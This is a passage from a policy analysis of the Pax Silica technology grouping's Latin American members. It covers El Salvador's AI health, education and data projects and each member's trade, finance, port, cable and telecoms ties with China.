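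The best argument for nearby production is insurance. A war or blockade around Taiwan could interrupt shipping across much of East Asia, and a plant in Central America could keep working if it still had silicon and substrates. The United States and its allies would all benefit, but the company that owns the plant would bear the extra cost. In the example above, keeping the second plant open costs $60 million a year, almost a quarter of the Pax Fund.

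A tariff advantage could outweigh the savings from using one large plant. If the United States charged a 10 percent tariff on processors packaged in Asia and none on those packaged in Costa Rica, the difference on a $3,000 processor would be $300, compared with the $3 saved by using one large plant. Pax Silica does not offer its members any such advantage.

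## El Salvador's digital services and AI rules

El Salvador offers Pax Silica a government that buys AI quickly and laws meant to attract technology companies. It has no copper or lithium mines, canal or chip industry. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, holds 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature, so he can turn a proposal into law within days.

### DoctorSV

The government launched DoctorSV, a free app for non-emergency medical care, in November 2025 with Google and the Latin American development bank CAF, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2026). The patient creates a record and enters symptoms into a form. The software analyses the answers and books an appointment with a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. The AI then recommends tests and monitors the treatment, according to *DoctorSV*, an article on the German technology site heise online. The doctors work by video call. Google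 Cloud, which supplies the platform, says it also handles electronic prescriptions and connects to laboratories and pharmacies.

The OECD's *El Salvador Entrusts Public Healthcare Management to Google's AI System* (2026) describes a system that manages diagnoses autonomously, but the entry is AI-generated, comes from an incident database and does not represent the OECD's views. According to heise online, a doctor decides. If that is right, a misdiagnosed patient at least has an identifiable person to hold responsible.

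DoctorSV handled 5.4 million consultations in its first year and had two million registered users and more than 3,300 doctors, according to Díaz Díaz's *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador* (2026). The country has about six million people. Periódico Equilibrium's *DoctorSV registra 5.4 millones de consultas en primer año* (2026) reports only 1.4 million downloads, perhaps because families share a phone. Google Cloud's figure of 2.3 million users is higher than the government's, possibly because the company counts differently.

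Use of DoctorSV has grown quickly. In early July the government reported more than 3 million consultations, according to Diario La Página's *El Salvador impulsa la transformación digital con enfoque en derechos humanos* (2026). The service therefore handled up to 2.4 million in the four months before that, or about 19,000 a day. That is roughly six for each doctor, and well below the 30,000 a day the government says the service can handle.

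The quality of the care is harder to judge. *DoctorSV’s 93% Accuracy Positions El Salvador as a Global Benchmark* (2025), published on the pro-government site El Salvador in English, quotes Bukele claiming a "validated diagnostic accuracy of 93%". He did not say who validated the figure or which illnesses it covered. If it applied to all 5.4 million consultations, about 380,000 diagnoses would have been wrong. Many would be harmless, such as confusing two kinds of cold, but a single percentage cannot show how often the service misses a heart attack. Google Cloud reports 97 percent satisfaction, but this measures whether patients liked the service. No independent evaluation of the diagnoses appears to be public.

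#### The money and the staff

Google and El Salvador announced a seven-year agreement in 2023, and the legislature then required the state to allocate at least $500 million to it, or about $71 million a year. The money is for a programme that includes DoctorSV. The contract details remain classified, according to MercoPress (2026).

A separate $77 million loan pays for DoctorSV purchases and for the staff who treat patients by video, according to *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment* (Alvarado and Reyes, 2026). Alvarado and Reyes also found that a pharmacy chain run by Erick Vega, a close friend of the president, won the contract to store and deliver the service's medicines, and that companies had only three and a half hours to submit bids. Fourteen did, so there was some competition, but such a short window favours anyone who knew about the contract in advance.

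The government dismissed 7,700 health workers in 2025, during spending cuts agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Conadesa, which campaigns for public healthcare, calls DoctorSV a disguised privatisation. That description does not quite fit, because the service is free and state-funded, although private companies now do important parts of the work. The loss of staff is a more serious concern, because a doctor on a screen cannot vaccinate a child or examine a painful abdomen. When Bukele presented the second phase in April, his government promised the best public healthcare system in the world. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) treated this promise as part of wider hype about AI.

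### AI tutoring in public schools

In December 2025 El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that the chatbot Grok would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The tutor is supposed to follow the national curriculum and adapt to each pupil's pace. Google has worked with the education ministry since 2020 and supplied schools with its Workspace software, according to Google's *Hello, El Salvador! We’re opening our new offices to support digital transformation*.

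The figure of one million pupils is a target. Neither the number who use Grok nor the price appears to be public. Vice President Félix Ulloa described the tutoring programme to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in July, but Diario La Página's account of the meeting does not name the supplier or give a number of pupils.

Introducing the tutor gradually would make it easy to evaluate. The ministry could choose at random which schools get it first and compare their test results with those of schools still waiting. No such study is known. Parents have reason to ask about safeguards, since Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July 2025.

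### The Nemotron dataset and Nvidia's machines

The Nemotron project is a dataset of invented people, not a Salvadoran AI model. The national AI agency, ANIA, created it with Nvidia and the company WideLabs from official statistics, including the 2024 census, according to Dinero's *El Salvador launches its first open dataset of synthetic people*. Each profile has a realistic combination of age, place and occupation. Anyone can use the profiles for free.

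NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* lists about 148,000 records and one million "personas" for El Salvador, so each record apparently describes one invented person in seven ways. A developer could use a record to simulate a 60-year-old farmer asking a digital assistant about a pension, and check whether the assistant interprets the question correctly. This avoids using real people's data. But a language model writes the personas and may fill them with stereotypes, so the developer still needs to test the assistant with real farmers.

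Nvidia has published similar datasets for Japan, India, Brazil and other countries. Its page showed 709 downloads of the El Salvador dataset and about 8,000 of the South Korea one.

ANIA also has four DGX Spark computers, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster* (2026). These desktop machines cost about $4,000 each when Nvidia launched them. They are useful for experiments and running small models, but one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has more than 30 times the computing power of all four combined.

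The government says it also has B300 chips, in a national cluster supplied through the American company Hydra Host. Stacy Herbert, one of the officials behind the AI strategy, said the cluster was ready 14 months after Bukele's first meeting on the subject (El Salvador in English, 2026). The number of chips does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether the cluster could train a large model or only run existing ones.

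### Tax breaks and protection for developers

A 2023 law exempts qualifying technology businesses from income tax, municipal taxes and import duties for 15 years. The ordinary corporate tax rate is 30 percent for all but small companies, so a company with a profit of $10 million a year would save $45 million in income tax over the 15 years. It would pay no income tax in the first 12 years, while the service company in Costa Rica's free zone described earlier would pay $6 million. For many employers, Costa Rica's larger pool of engineers is probably worth more than that difference.

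The AI law of February 2025 created ANIA and gives researchers and developers legal safeguards, which are meant to protect a developer when someone else misuses the technology. If a company publishes a voice model and a criminal uses it to imitate a bank customer, the criminal remains responsible, but the customer may find it harder to get compensation from the company. This protection is attractive to developers who publish their models openly, since they cannot control how others use the models. It is less clear how it would apply to a supplier like Google, whose system is part of a public health service.

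In September 2026 the legislature added special rules for "national" projects in AI and robotics, including data centres. Under certain conditions, the government can award contracts for these projects without an ordinary tender. ANIA decides which projects qualify, and they can include work already under way (Alegria, 2026, *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*). The law also makes it easier to hire foreign specialists.

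### Who supervises the government's AI?

ANIA both promotes AI and supervises compliance with the AI law. When it finds a possible breach, it can file a complaint with the responsible authority. *Ginger Luckey Gaetz se incorpora como asesora de la Agencia IA* (Alegria, 2026) explained that the agency has administrative autonomy but is linked to the executive through the Presidency. Its supervisory role is therefore awkward if a project that it selected and the president supports breaks the rules.

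Data protection has a similar weakness. Under a 2024 law, people can ask to see, correct or delete their personal data, and the State Cybersecurity Agency supervises compliance. A patient who believed the government had misused a DoctorSV record would have to complain to the agency's director, whom the president appoints. The courts offer limited reassurance, because Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced the top constitutional judges in 2021.

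Data protection experts warn that a foreign company controls the systems that hold the population's health data, according to MercoPress. Other critics see their own government as the greater threat to privacy. In 2022 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists. The government denied responsibility.

An opinion article in El Faro, a Salvadoran news site, also linked DoctorSV to reports that Washington wants access to Africans' personal data in return for health aid. El Salvador has signed an agreement under the same US health strategy. This is a good reason to publish the terms, but it does not show that the US government has received Salvadoran records.

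The government replies that speed and legal certainty attract investors. Herbert contrasts the government's approach with long feasibility studies. Vice President Ulloa said in October that the government had promoted more than 40 economic laws to provide transparency and legal certainty for business, according to Diario La Página's *Vicepresidente Ulloa destaca avances económicos y tecnológicos* (2026).

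The argument about speed is convincing, since DoctorSV reached millions of consultations within a year. The argument about certainty is weaker, because a government that can pass a law in days can repeal it just as quickly. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and withdrew that status in 2025, after spending $329 million on it, according to MercoPress. Technology companies may trust Bukele to keep his promises, but a 15-year tax exemption also depends on his successors.

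### Could El Salvador host data centres?

El Salvador is not publicly known to have a large commercial data centre for AI, and its small electricity system would make one difficult to supply. The country uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would need:

100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 0.88 terawatt-hours, or about an eighth of national consumption

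That would be a medium-sized site by 2026 standards. El Salvador has geothermal plants, which suit data centres because they run day and night, but new wells take years to develop. It also has a large gas-fired plant, which opened in 2022 but depends on imported gas. The government wants nuclear power too, but that will not add to the supply this decade.

ANIA's first director, Mario Flamenco, resigned on 1 July, days after the Pax Silica summit, to work on energy and infrastructure, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

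International connections are another limit. El Salvador has only a Pacific coast and long had no submarine cable of its own, so its internet traffic crossed neighbouring countries by land to reach one. That is good enough for video consultations, but a company serving customers abroad would want several independent routes so that one damaged cable did not cut it off. Short delays do not matter for training a model, so electricity is the bigger obstacle there.

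Skills and data are also scarce. *El Salvador entre los países con menor preparación de la IA* (2026) placed the country among the least prepared for AI, based on work by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America.

### Digital trade with the United States

El Salvador and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 29 January 2026, five months before the Pax Silica summit. El Salvador agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Digital services taxes usually apply to the revenue of large online businesses like Google, not to their profit. El Salvador also agreed to support a permanent worldwide ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads.

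These promises change little for El Salvador for now, because it had no digital services tax and the Central American free trade agreement already ruled out customs duties on digital products. The new agreement also follows the usual US approach of letting data move freely between trusted countries, which could make it harder for a later government to require Google to store health records in El Salvador. For an American cloud company, the agreement is more useful than the Pax Silica Declaration, which contains no comparable obligations.

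### Customer or supplier?

Official contacts since June suggest that El Salvador is mainly a customer. Diario La Página's *El Salvador lleva su visión tecnológica a Washington* (2026) reports that Ambassador Milena Mayorga thanked Google and the US Export-Import Bank for highlighting her country at an AI event in Washington in September. The bank helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. In October, Bukele discussed adopting technology infrastructure with Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, according to Urías's *La subsecretaria estadounidense elogia a Bukele* (2026). Rogers also brought a $100,000 grant for cataloguing archaeological objects. Neither meeting is known to have produced a Pax Silica project.

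El Salvador's clearest contribution as a supplier is capacitors, which get much less attention than its AI projects. Kyocera AVX, a Japanese-owned company, makes them there, and they are among the country's main manufactured exports. These small parts store charge and steady the voltage on circuit boards, including those in servers. It is not known how many of the Salvadoran capacitors end up in AI hardware, and the factory predates Pax Silica by decades.

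The government could also offer American companies a place to test public services on a national scale. DoctorSV gives Google experience it can use to sell similar systems elsewhere, and Google Cloud already promotes DoctorSV as a model for other countries. El Salvador could ask for something in return, such as lower prices or a guarantee of continued service. The guarantee would be valuable because DoctorSV runs on Gemini. If Washington restricted foreign access to Gemini, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June, the doctors could still make video calls, but they might lose the AI that sorts patients and monitors their treatment.

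## How membership affects relations with China

None of the five countries has visibly lost much business with China by joining Pax Silica. Argentina's central bank renewed a $19 billion currency agreement with China's central bank less than six weeks after Argentina joined. The best-known setbacks for Chinese companies, in Panama's ports, Chile's cable plans and Costa Rica's 5G network, all began before those countries joined.

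### Trade, loans and infrastructure

Chile is the only one of the five that clearly sells more to China than to the United States. The table shows approximate goods exports in 2024, excluding re-exports from Panama's free zones.

| Country | Exports to China (billion dollars) | Exports to the United States (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 6 | 6.5 |
| Chile | 38 | 16 |
| Costa Rica | 0.4 | 9 |
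| El Salvador | Less than 0.1 | 2 |
| Panama | Less than 0.1 | 0.2 |

A 10 percent fall in Chile's sales to China would cost Chile $3.8 billion, equal to almost a quarter of its sales to the United States. Panama exported far more to China before the Cobre Panamá mine closed. It is now exposed mainly through shipping, since Chinese cargo uses the canal and Panamanian-registered ships call at Chinese ports.

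China is South America's largest trading partner and has free trade agreements with Chile and Costa Rica, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Chonn Ching (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that such ties do not always bring political control, using Costa Rica as an example. Trade figures support her point, since Costa Rica sells more than 20 times as much to the United States as to China.

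#### Argentina's currency swap

The most important financial link is Argentina's currency swap with China, which lets Argentina's central bank borrow yuan against pesos. The bank announced on 5 August that the two sides had renewed the full 130 billion yuan and extended the term from three years to five (BCRA, 2026).

Argentina counts the whole Chinese swap line in its reserves but can spend only the part it has activated, currently 35 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. It owes China only what it uses, and that debt fell from about $3 billion at the end of 2024 to $675 million in mid-January 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Argentina renews $19bn China swap line for five more years* (2026). Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina renews US$19-billion China swap for another five years* (2026) describes the $5 billion as money Argentina has been using since 2023, but Argentina had repaid most of it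 by January 2026.

The swap makes up about 40 percent of Argentina's gross reserves. If China ended it, Argentina would lose little spendable cash, but its central bank would look much weaker to creditors. Washington has tried to reduce this dependence. Mauricio Claver-Carone, then a US special envoy, called the swap "extortionate" in April 2025, and the US Treasury opened its own $20 billion swap line for Argentina that October. The Star's *Milei guts China currency lifeline after Trump ultimatum on financial ties* (2026) linked the repayments to American pressure. Even so, Argentina kept the agreement and got a longer term.

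#### Power lines, roads and a stadium

Chinese companies control 57 percent of Chile's power grid, according to Ellis, an American specialist on China's role in Latin America. The figure probably refers to local distribution, where China's State Grid bought two large companies. A data centre in Chile could therefore meet every Pax Silica standard for trusted equipment and still buy its electricity through a Chinese-owned network.

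In Costa Rica, a Chinese state bank lent about $400 million to widen the main road to the Caribbean ports. Chinese banks also agreed to finance two large dams in Argentine Patagonia, but work on them has repeatedly stopped. China is giving El Salvador a national stadium, which was half finished by early June, according to Chaufa's *Argentina pulls back on currency swap & Wang Yi's UN LAC meetings*, a newsletter on China and Latin America.

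### What membership could change

Most effects of membership on these ties are still only possible.

| Area | What had happened by early December 2026 | What membership could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | No known new screening law in the five countries as a result of joining | Reviews of Chinese bids for mines, ports or power companies |
| Telecoms and cloud | Costa Rica excluded Chinese suppliers from 5G in 2023 | Similar rules elsewhere, including for government cloud contracts |
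| Ports | Panama removed CK Hutchison before it joined | Tenders that exclude Chinese operators |
| Cables | Chile has neither approved nor rejected a Chinese cable | Rejection, or approval with security conditions |
| Mineral sales | No known shift away from Chinese buyers | Long-term contracts with manufacturers in member countries |

Investment screening would probably make the biggest difference. If a Chinese state company wanted to buy another Chilean electricity distributor, a screening law would let the government block the purchase for security reasons or demand that Chileans run the control room. Without such a law, the government can object mainly on grounds of competition or sector rules. Pressure to pass one is more likely to come through the Shield of the Americas than through Pax Silica.

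In mid-May, shortly before Argentina joined Pax Silica, President Milei's government approved investment incentives for a $1.2 billion mining project led by the Chinese company Ganfeng, as Chaufa reported.

### The Panama Canal ports

CK Hutchison is a private conglomerate based in Hong Kong. From 1997 its subsidiary Panama Ports Company ran the Balboa terminal at the Pacific end of the canal and the Cristóbal terminal at the Atlantic end. The two terminals together handle nearly 4 million standard container units a year, more than a third of Panama's total.

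In 2025 President Trump wrongly accused China of "running the Panama Canal". A Panamanian state agency operates the canal, and CK Hutchison only loaded and unloaded ships. His concern about the ports was more reasonable, because a terminal operator can see whose cargo passes through and could delay it in a crisis.

CK Hutchison agreed in March 2025 to sell the two terminals, along with dozens of others, to a group that included the American investment firm BlackRock. The deal stalled after Beijing intervened. China threatened to block the sale unless its state shipping company COSCO received majority ownership, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CFR's *China in Latin America December 2025* (2025).

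On 29 January 2026, Panama's Supreme Court announced that the laws behind CK Hutchison's port terminal concession were unconstitutional (The Maritime Executive, *Panama Court Finds CK Hutchison's Port Terminal Concession Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling covered both the original 1997 contract and a 25-year extension from 2021.

It took effect on 23 February, when the official gazette published it. The government occupied both terminals the same day and took over the cranes, vehicles, computers and software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Panama orders occupation of 2 key canal ports after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The decree did not permanently transfer ownership of the equipment.

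APM Terminals, part of the Danish group Maersk, and TiL, part of the shipping company MSC, became the interim operators. The government allowed up to 18 months to award two new concessions to two different companies, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Occupies Hutchison’s Terminals After Court Publishes Decision* (2026). That would put the deadline in August 2027. Maersk confirmed in October that it wanted to compete for a permanent role, Hubert Garrido reports in *Naviera Maersk ratifica interés en administrar puertos de Panamá* (2026).

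#### Law or politics?

Panama insists that its judges acted independently. IntelliNews' *China weaponises port inspections to punish Panama over ports ruling* accepts that the court may have had solid legal grounds but argues that the outcome was exactly what Washington wanted. It is only partly right to describe the interim operators as the same consortium that had tried to buy the ports, because TiL belonged to that group but Maersk did not.

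The court's record gives Panama's account some support. In 2023 the court also struck down the contract for the Cobre Panamá mine, which had a Canadian owner, so a company can lose a concession in Panama without having links to China. American pressure may still have encouraged officials to challenge this concession.

Pax Silica did not cause the result. The lawsuits against the concession and Trump's campaign over the canal both began months before the group existed, and the ruling came five months before Panama signed the Declaration.

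#### China's retaliation

Beijing warned that Panama would pay a "heavy price". COSCO suspended its services at Balboa, and China's transport ministry summoned Maersk and MSC for talks. Chinese port inspectors also began detaining many more Panamanian-flagged ships. Inspectors in any country may hold a foreign ship until its owner fixes a safety problem, so China could present each detention as routine.

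| Month in 2026 | Panama-flagged ships detained in China |
|---|---|
| February | 20 |
| March | 92 |
| April | 135 |
| May | 140 |
| June | 64 |

The figures come from IntelliNews, which used records from the regional inspection network. US Federal Maritime Commission Chairman DiBella said in *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels* that the inspections followed informal directives and appeared intended to punish Panama. He speaks for a party to the dispute, but it is hard to think of a technical reason for detentions to rise sevenfold in three months. More than 8,800 ships fly Panama's flag, and the pressure works because shipowners can avoid it by registering their ships in another country, which costs Panama fees.

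Schuler (2026) reported in *US-Led Bloc Condemns China Pressure on Panama-Flagged Ships* that in late April the United States and five other governments issued a statement supporting Panama. The Rio Times' *U.S. and 5 Allies Warn China Over Panama Ship Detentions* lists the five as Bolivia, Costa Rica, Guyana, Paraguay, and Trinidad and Tobago. Argentina, Chile and El Salvador were not among them. Beijing dismissed the statement as a smear.

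Detentions still rose slightly in May, then fell by more than half in June. By then the two foreign ministers had met in New York, and President José Raúl Mulino had suggested the countries could renew an agreement that gives Panamanian ships advantages in China. Direct talks may have helped more than the allies' statement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

#### The bill

Panama Ports Company is seeking at least $2 billion from Panama in arbitration. In August its parent, CK Hutchison, opened a second case under an investment treaty, seeking more than $1.5 billion. Panama Ports Company also has a claim against Maersk in London, according to gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026). The two claims against Panama concern the same ports, so the companies are unlikely to collect both in full. Analysts quoted in the article expected the case to take years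 and end in a smaller settlement.

Panama cannot rely only on its own Supreme Court's ruling, because an investment tribunal applies international law. IISD's *Panama Faces USD 2 Billion Claim* (2026) raises the open question of how much weight tribunals should give to such a ruling. Panama is paying an international law firm $3.8 million to defend the country, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

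Future tenders will give a better idea of whether membership influences port policy. Besides Balboa and Cristóbal, the canal authority plans two new container terminals and expects to award them around mid-2027, according to MarineLink's *Panama Canal to Name Terminal Bidders as Expansion Plans Advance* (2026). The authority's administrator named Maersk and MSC as possible bidders but did not disclose the shortlist.

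### The Chile-China cable

State-owned China Mobile wants to lay a fibre-optic cable from Hong Kong to Concón, a coastal town near Valparaíso. The project, called Chile China Express, would give Chile a direct data link to China, its largest customer.

American officials see the cable as a security risk. A cable's operator controls the equipment where the cable comes ashore and could copy or interrupt the traffic. Encryption protects the content of most messages, but it does not hide who is communicating with whom or prevent an outage. Supporters can reply that every additional route makes Chile less dependent on its existing cables.

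On 20 February 2026 the United States revoked the visas of three officials in Chilean President Gabriel Boric's government, which had three weeks left in office. They were Juan Carlos Muñoz, the transport and telecommunications minister; Claudio Araya, his telecommunications under-secretary; and Guillermo Petersen, Araya's chief of staff. Washington accused them of undermining regional security, according to CFR's *China in Latin America February 2026* (2026).

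Boric called the decision a surprise. According to T13's *Cable chino* (2026), Araya and Petersen later told the New York Times that the government had known since January that the United States might do this. If they are right, the visa threat was already part of the negotiations while the officials were considering the project.

President Kast's government inherited the decision and has avoided making it:

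- **June:** Days before Chile joined Pax Silica, the Chinese cable was on hold while a rival project by Google and a Chilean state company moved ahead, according to T13's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026).
- **July:** The telecoms regulator, Subtel, asked the Chinese company for more information, as El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026) reported.
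- **September:** US ambassador Brandon Judd had declared the project over, but Louis de Grange, the minister responsible for telecoms, said the process was continuing (CNN Chile's *Biministro De Grange confirma vigencia de proyecto de cable submarino chino* (2026)). By then Subtel had raised more than seven points about cybersecurity and data protection, and the foreign ministry and the armed forces under-secretariat were also reviewing the plan, according to T13.
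- **November:** Kast left the cable off his list of priorities for a tour of Asia, according to BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026).

The visa sanctions came four months before Chile signed the Declaration, so membership did not cause them. Membership may now make the government less likely to approve the cable project, because Chile has said it will seek trusted cables. But the government could approve the project with strict conditions and argue that the conditions make it trustworthy.

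Delay suits Kast for now, since refusing the Chile-China Express cable could annoy China and approving it could expose his ministers to sanctions. But it also holds up a project that the economist Osvaldo Rosales still hoped in November would go ahead (Radio Infinita, *Es importante que el cable submarino Chile-China Express ojalá se concrete*, 2026). Google's planned cable to Australia weakens Rosales's case because it will give Chile another route across the Pacific, though not a direct link to China.

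### Costa Rica's 5G rules

Costa Rica excluded Chinese suppliers from its 5G networks in August 2023, more than two years before Pax Silica existed. President Rodrigo Chaves's decree requires suppliers to come from countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. The decree does not name China or Huawei, but China has not joined the convention, so Huawei cannot qualify, however secure its equipment may be.

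The government argued that the treaty gives investigators a way to work together after an attack, a concern since the 2022 ransomware attack. But the criterion is crude, because a country's membership of a treaty is weak evidence of whether a particular antenna or piece of software is secure. South Korea, later a founding member of Pax Silica, had not joined the treaty in 2023 either. Huawei challenged the decree in court.

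Washington strongly supported the decree. In 2025 it revoked the visas of several Costa Rican deputies who had opposed the decree, and a year later it used the same method in Chile.

The rules for new mobile networks have not ended Costa Rica's dependence on Huawei, as they do little about the cables and home routers already in place. The state telecoms company, ICE, tried to open its fixed fibre network to other brands, but Huawei would not guarantee that their devices would work with the equipment it had supplied years earlier. ICE might therefore have to keep buying Chinese devices through intermediaries, according to La Nación's *ICE buscó abrir su red de fibra óptica a otras marcas*. The columnist Eduardo Ulibarri argues in *El ICE, atrapado por Huawei* that this relationship restricts competition and leaves basic security questions unanswered.

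ICE has also had trouble building the 5G network. Its first award for the second part of the tender failed because of an error that ICE acknowledged, but it has since chosen one of eight bidders (El Financiero, *ICE adjudicó el segundo componente de su red móvil 5G*). In August 2026, ICE asked for 22 more days to re-award three contracts for the links that carry data across the network (Murillo, 2026, *ICE pide prórroga para readjudicación de tres partidas de licitación 5G*). Eight bidders competed even without Huawei, so its exclusion does not seem to be the main reason for the delay.

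In early 2026, ICE reported that a hacking group linked to China had spied on it. The Chinese ambassador asked for evidence, according to CFR's *China in Latin America March 2026* (2026). The incident strengthens the general case for caution but does not show that the hackers got in through Huawei equipment.

### What Beijing and Washington say

China has responded more mildly to Latin American countries joining Pax Silica than it did to the loss of the ports. On 10 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the cargo-verification project in Panama. He replied that "exclusive groupings" and geopolitical calculations do not help technological progress in Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). He called for open development of AI and announced no countermeasures.

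In August, Beijing accused Washington of pressing Latin American governments to cancel contracts with Chinese technology companies. *La postura china se impondrá ante las presiones de EEUU* (Pintado, 2026) quoted experts who expected China's position to prevail, but it appeared in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that has reasons to prefer that conclusion. In October, China's special representative for the region, Qiu Xiaoqi, took a softer line, saying that changes of government are internal matters and that China draws no "ideological divisions" (CNN Chile, *China dice que no establece “divisiones ideológicas” ante cambios de gobierno*, 2026).

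Beijing may be more worried about Taiwan than about the Declaration. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama all recognised Taiwan until they switched to China between 2007 and 2018. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi met his Costa Rican and Panamanian counterparts in May, he raised Taiwan with both. Chaufa took this as a sign that Beijing fears new unofficial ties between Taiwan and its former partners. Taiwan attended the Pax Silica launch as a guest, so such contacts could take place through the group.

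Pax Silica aims to reduce dependence on dominant suppliers and counter overcapacity, and these aims apply to China far more than to any other country. It is therefore fairer to describe the group as directed against dependence on China than to call it neutral. Washington presents it as a partnership that is not directed against anyone, which is correct in the narrow sense that the Declaration does not name China and members can still trade with it.

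### The Shield of the Americas

All five countries also belong to the Shield of the Americas. Two days before the group's first summit in March, military officials from the five and from other countries in the region signed a declaration with the United States on fighting drug gangs. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, which all had left-wing presidents at the time, did not take part, according to the intelligence company RANE. None of the three joined Pax Silica in June either.

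Political sympathy with Trump helped countries join, but it was not enough. Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and several other countries signed the security declaration in March without joining Pax Silica at the June summit. The absence of Brazil and Mexico, Latin America's two largest economies, limits what the group can do in the region, because either could offer Chinese companies a large market even if all five members closed theirs.

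The overlap between the two groups could also be a weakness. If voters come to see Pax Silica as part of an alliance with Trump, a new president may want to leave it even if its technology projects are useful.

### Would membership survive an election?

A future president who dislikes Pax Silica could stop attending meetings, because the Declaration is not binding. El Salvador and Argentina are due to vote in 2027. Bukele is the strong favourite in El Salvador, so Argentina's election in October is the first serious test of whether a member will stay involved. Panama votes in 2029, and the current governments' terms in Chile and Costa Rica run until 2030.

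Two recent reversals show how easily such commitments can end. Argentina accepted an invitation to join the BRICS group of emerging economies in August 2023, and Milei reversed that decision four months later. Panama joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure initiative in 2017 and announced in February 2025 that it would leave.

Arrangements that bring in money last longer. Argentina's swap with China dates from 2009 and has survived presidents of the left and right. Milei said as a candidate, "I don't trade with communists", but as president he has extended the swap until 2031, more than three years beyond the end of his term and two years beyond the end of Trump's. Chile's free trade agreement with China has also survived several changes of government since 2006.

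The argument that like-minded governments make fragile partners is persuasive while Pax Silica is mainly a declaration. It would be much weaker if the group produced factories, purchase contracts or jobs that a new president would not want to lose. Bean similarly warns that the approach will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits. He is more confident about the United States, where he sees support in both parties for American leadership in technology. Even so, Trump's successor may not want to pursue that leadership through Pax Silica.

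### Does joining give small countries bargaining power?

Joining Pax Silica may help a small country bargain with both China and the United States, if each fears losing it to the other. China could work harder to keep its position, and Washington could become more willing to listen to the new member. Argentina is the most encouraging case, although membership probably contributed little there. Within ten months, it had a $20 billion credit line from the United States and then got a longer agreement from China. However, the American credit line came before Pax Silica existed, and talks on the Chinese renewal were already under way in May.

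In theory, Chile has the strongest position because both the United States and China want its copper and lithium. Yet it faced higher US tariffs within weeks of signing, and it still cannot decide on the cable without risking a penalty from one of them. Panama has fared worse. It gave the United States the result it wanted at the ports, and Panamanian shipowners and taxpayers are bearing much of the cost.

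El Salvador and Costa Rica sell so little to China that a threat to move closer to Beijing would not be very credible. They can offer the United States political support and a convenient location, but so can their neighbours.

Membership might help more if the five acted together. They could jointly ask for compensation when a member suffers Chinese retaliation, or for advance warning before Washington imposes tariffs or visa sanctions, but they are not known to have tried. This would be difficult because the United States negotiates separate projects with each member and the five compete for the same money. When China pressured Panama in the spring, Costa Rica was the only one of the other four to sign the statement of support.

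The United States has also used coercion, including against elected deputies in Costa Rica, as critics worried about sovereignty point out. But staying outside Pax Silica would not have protected these countries, because the American visa sanctions and the Chinese ship detentions both began before any of the five joined.
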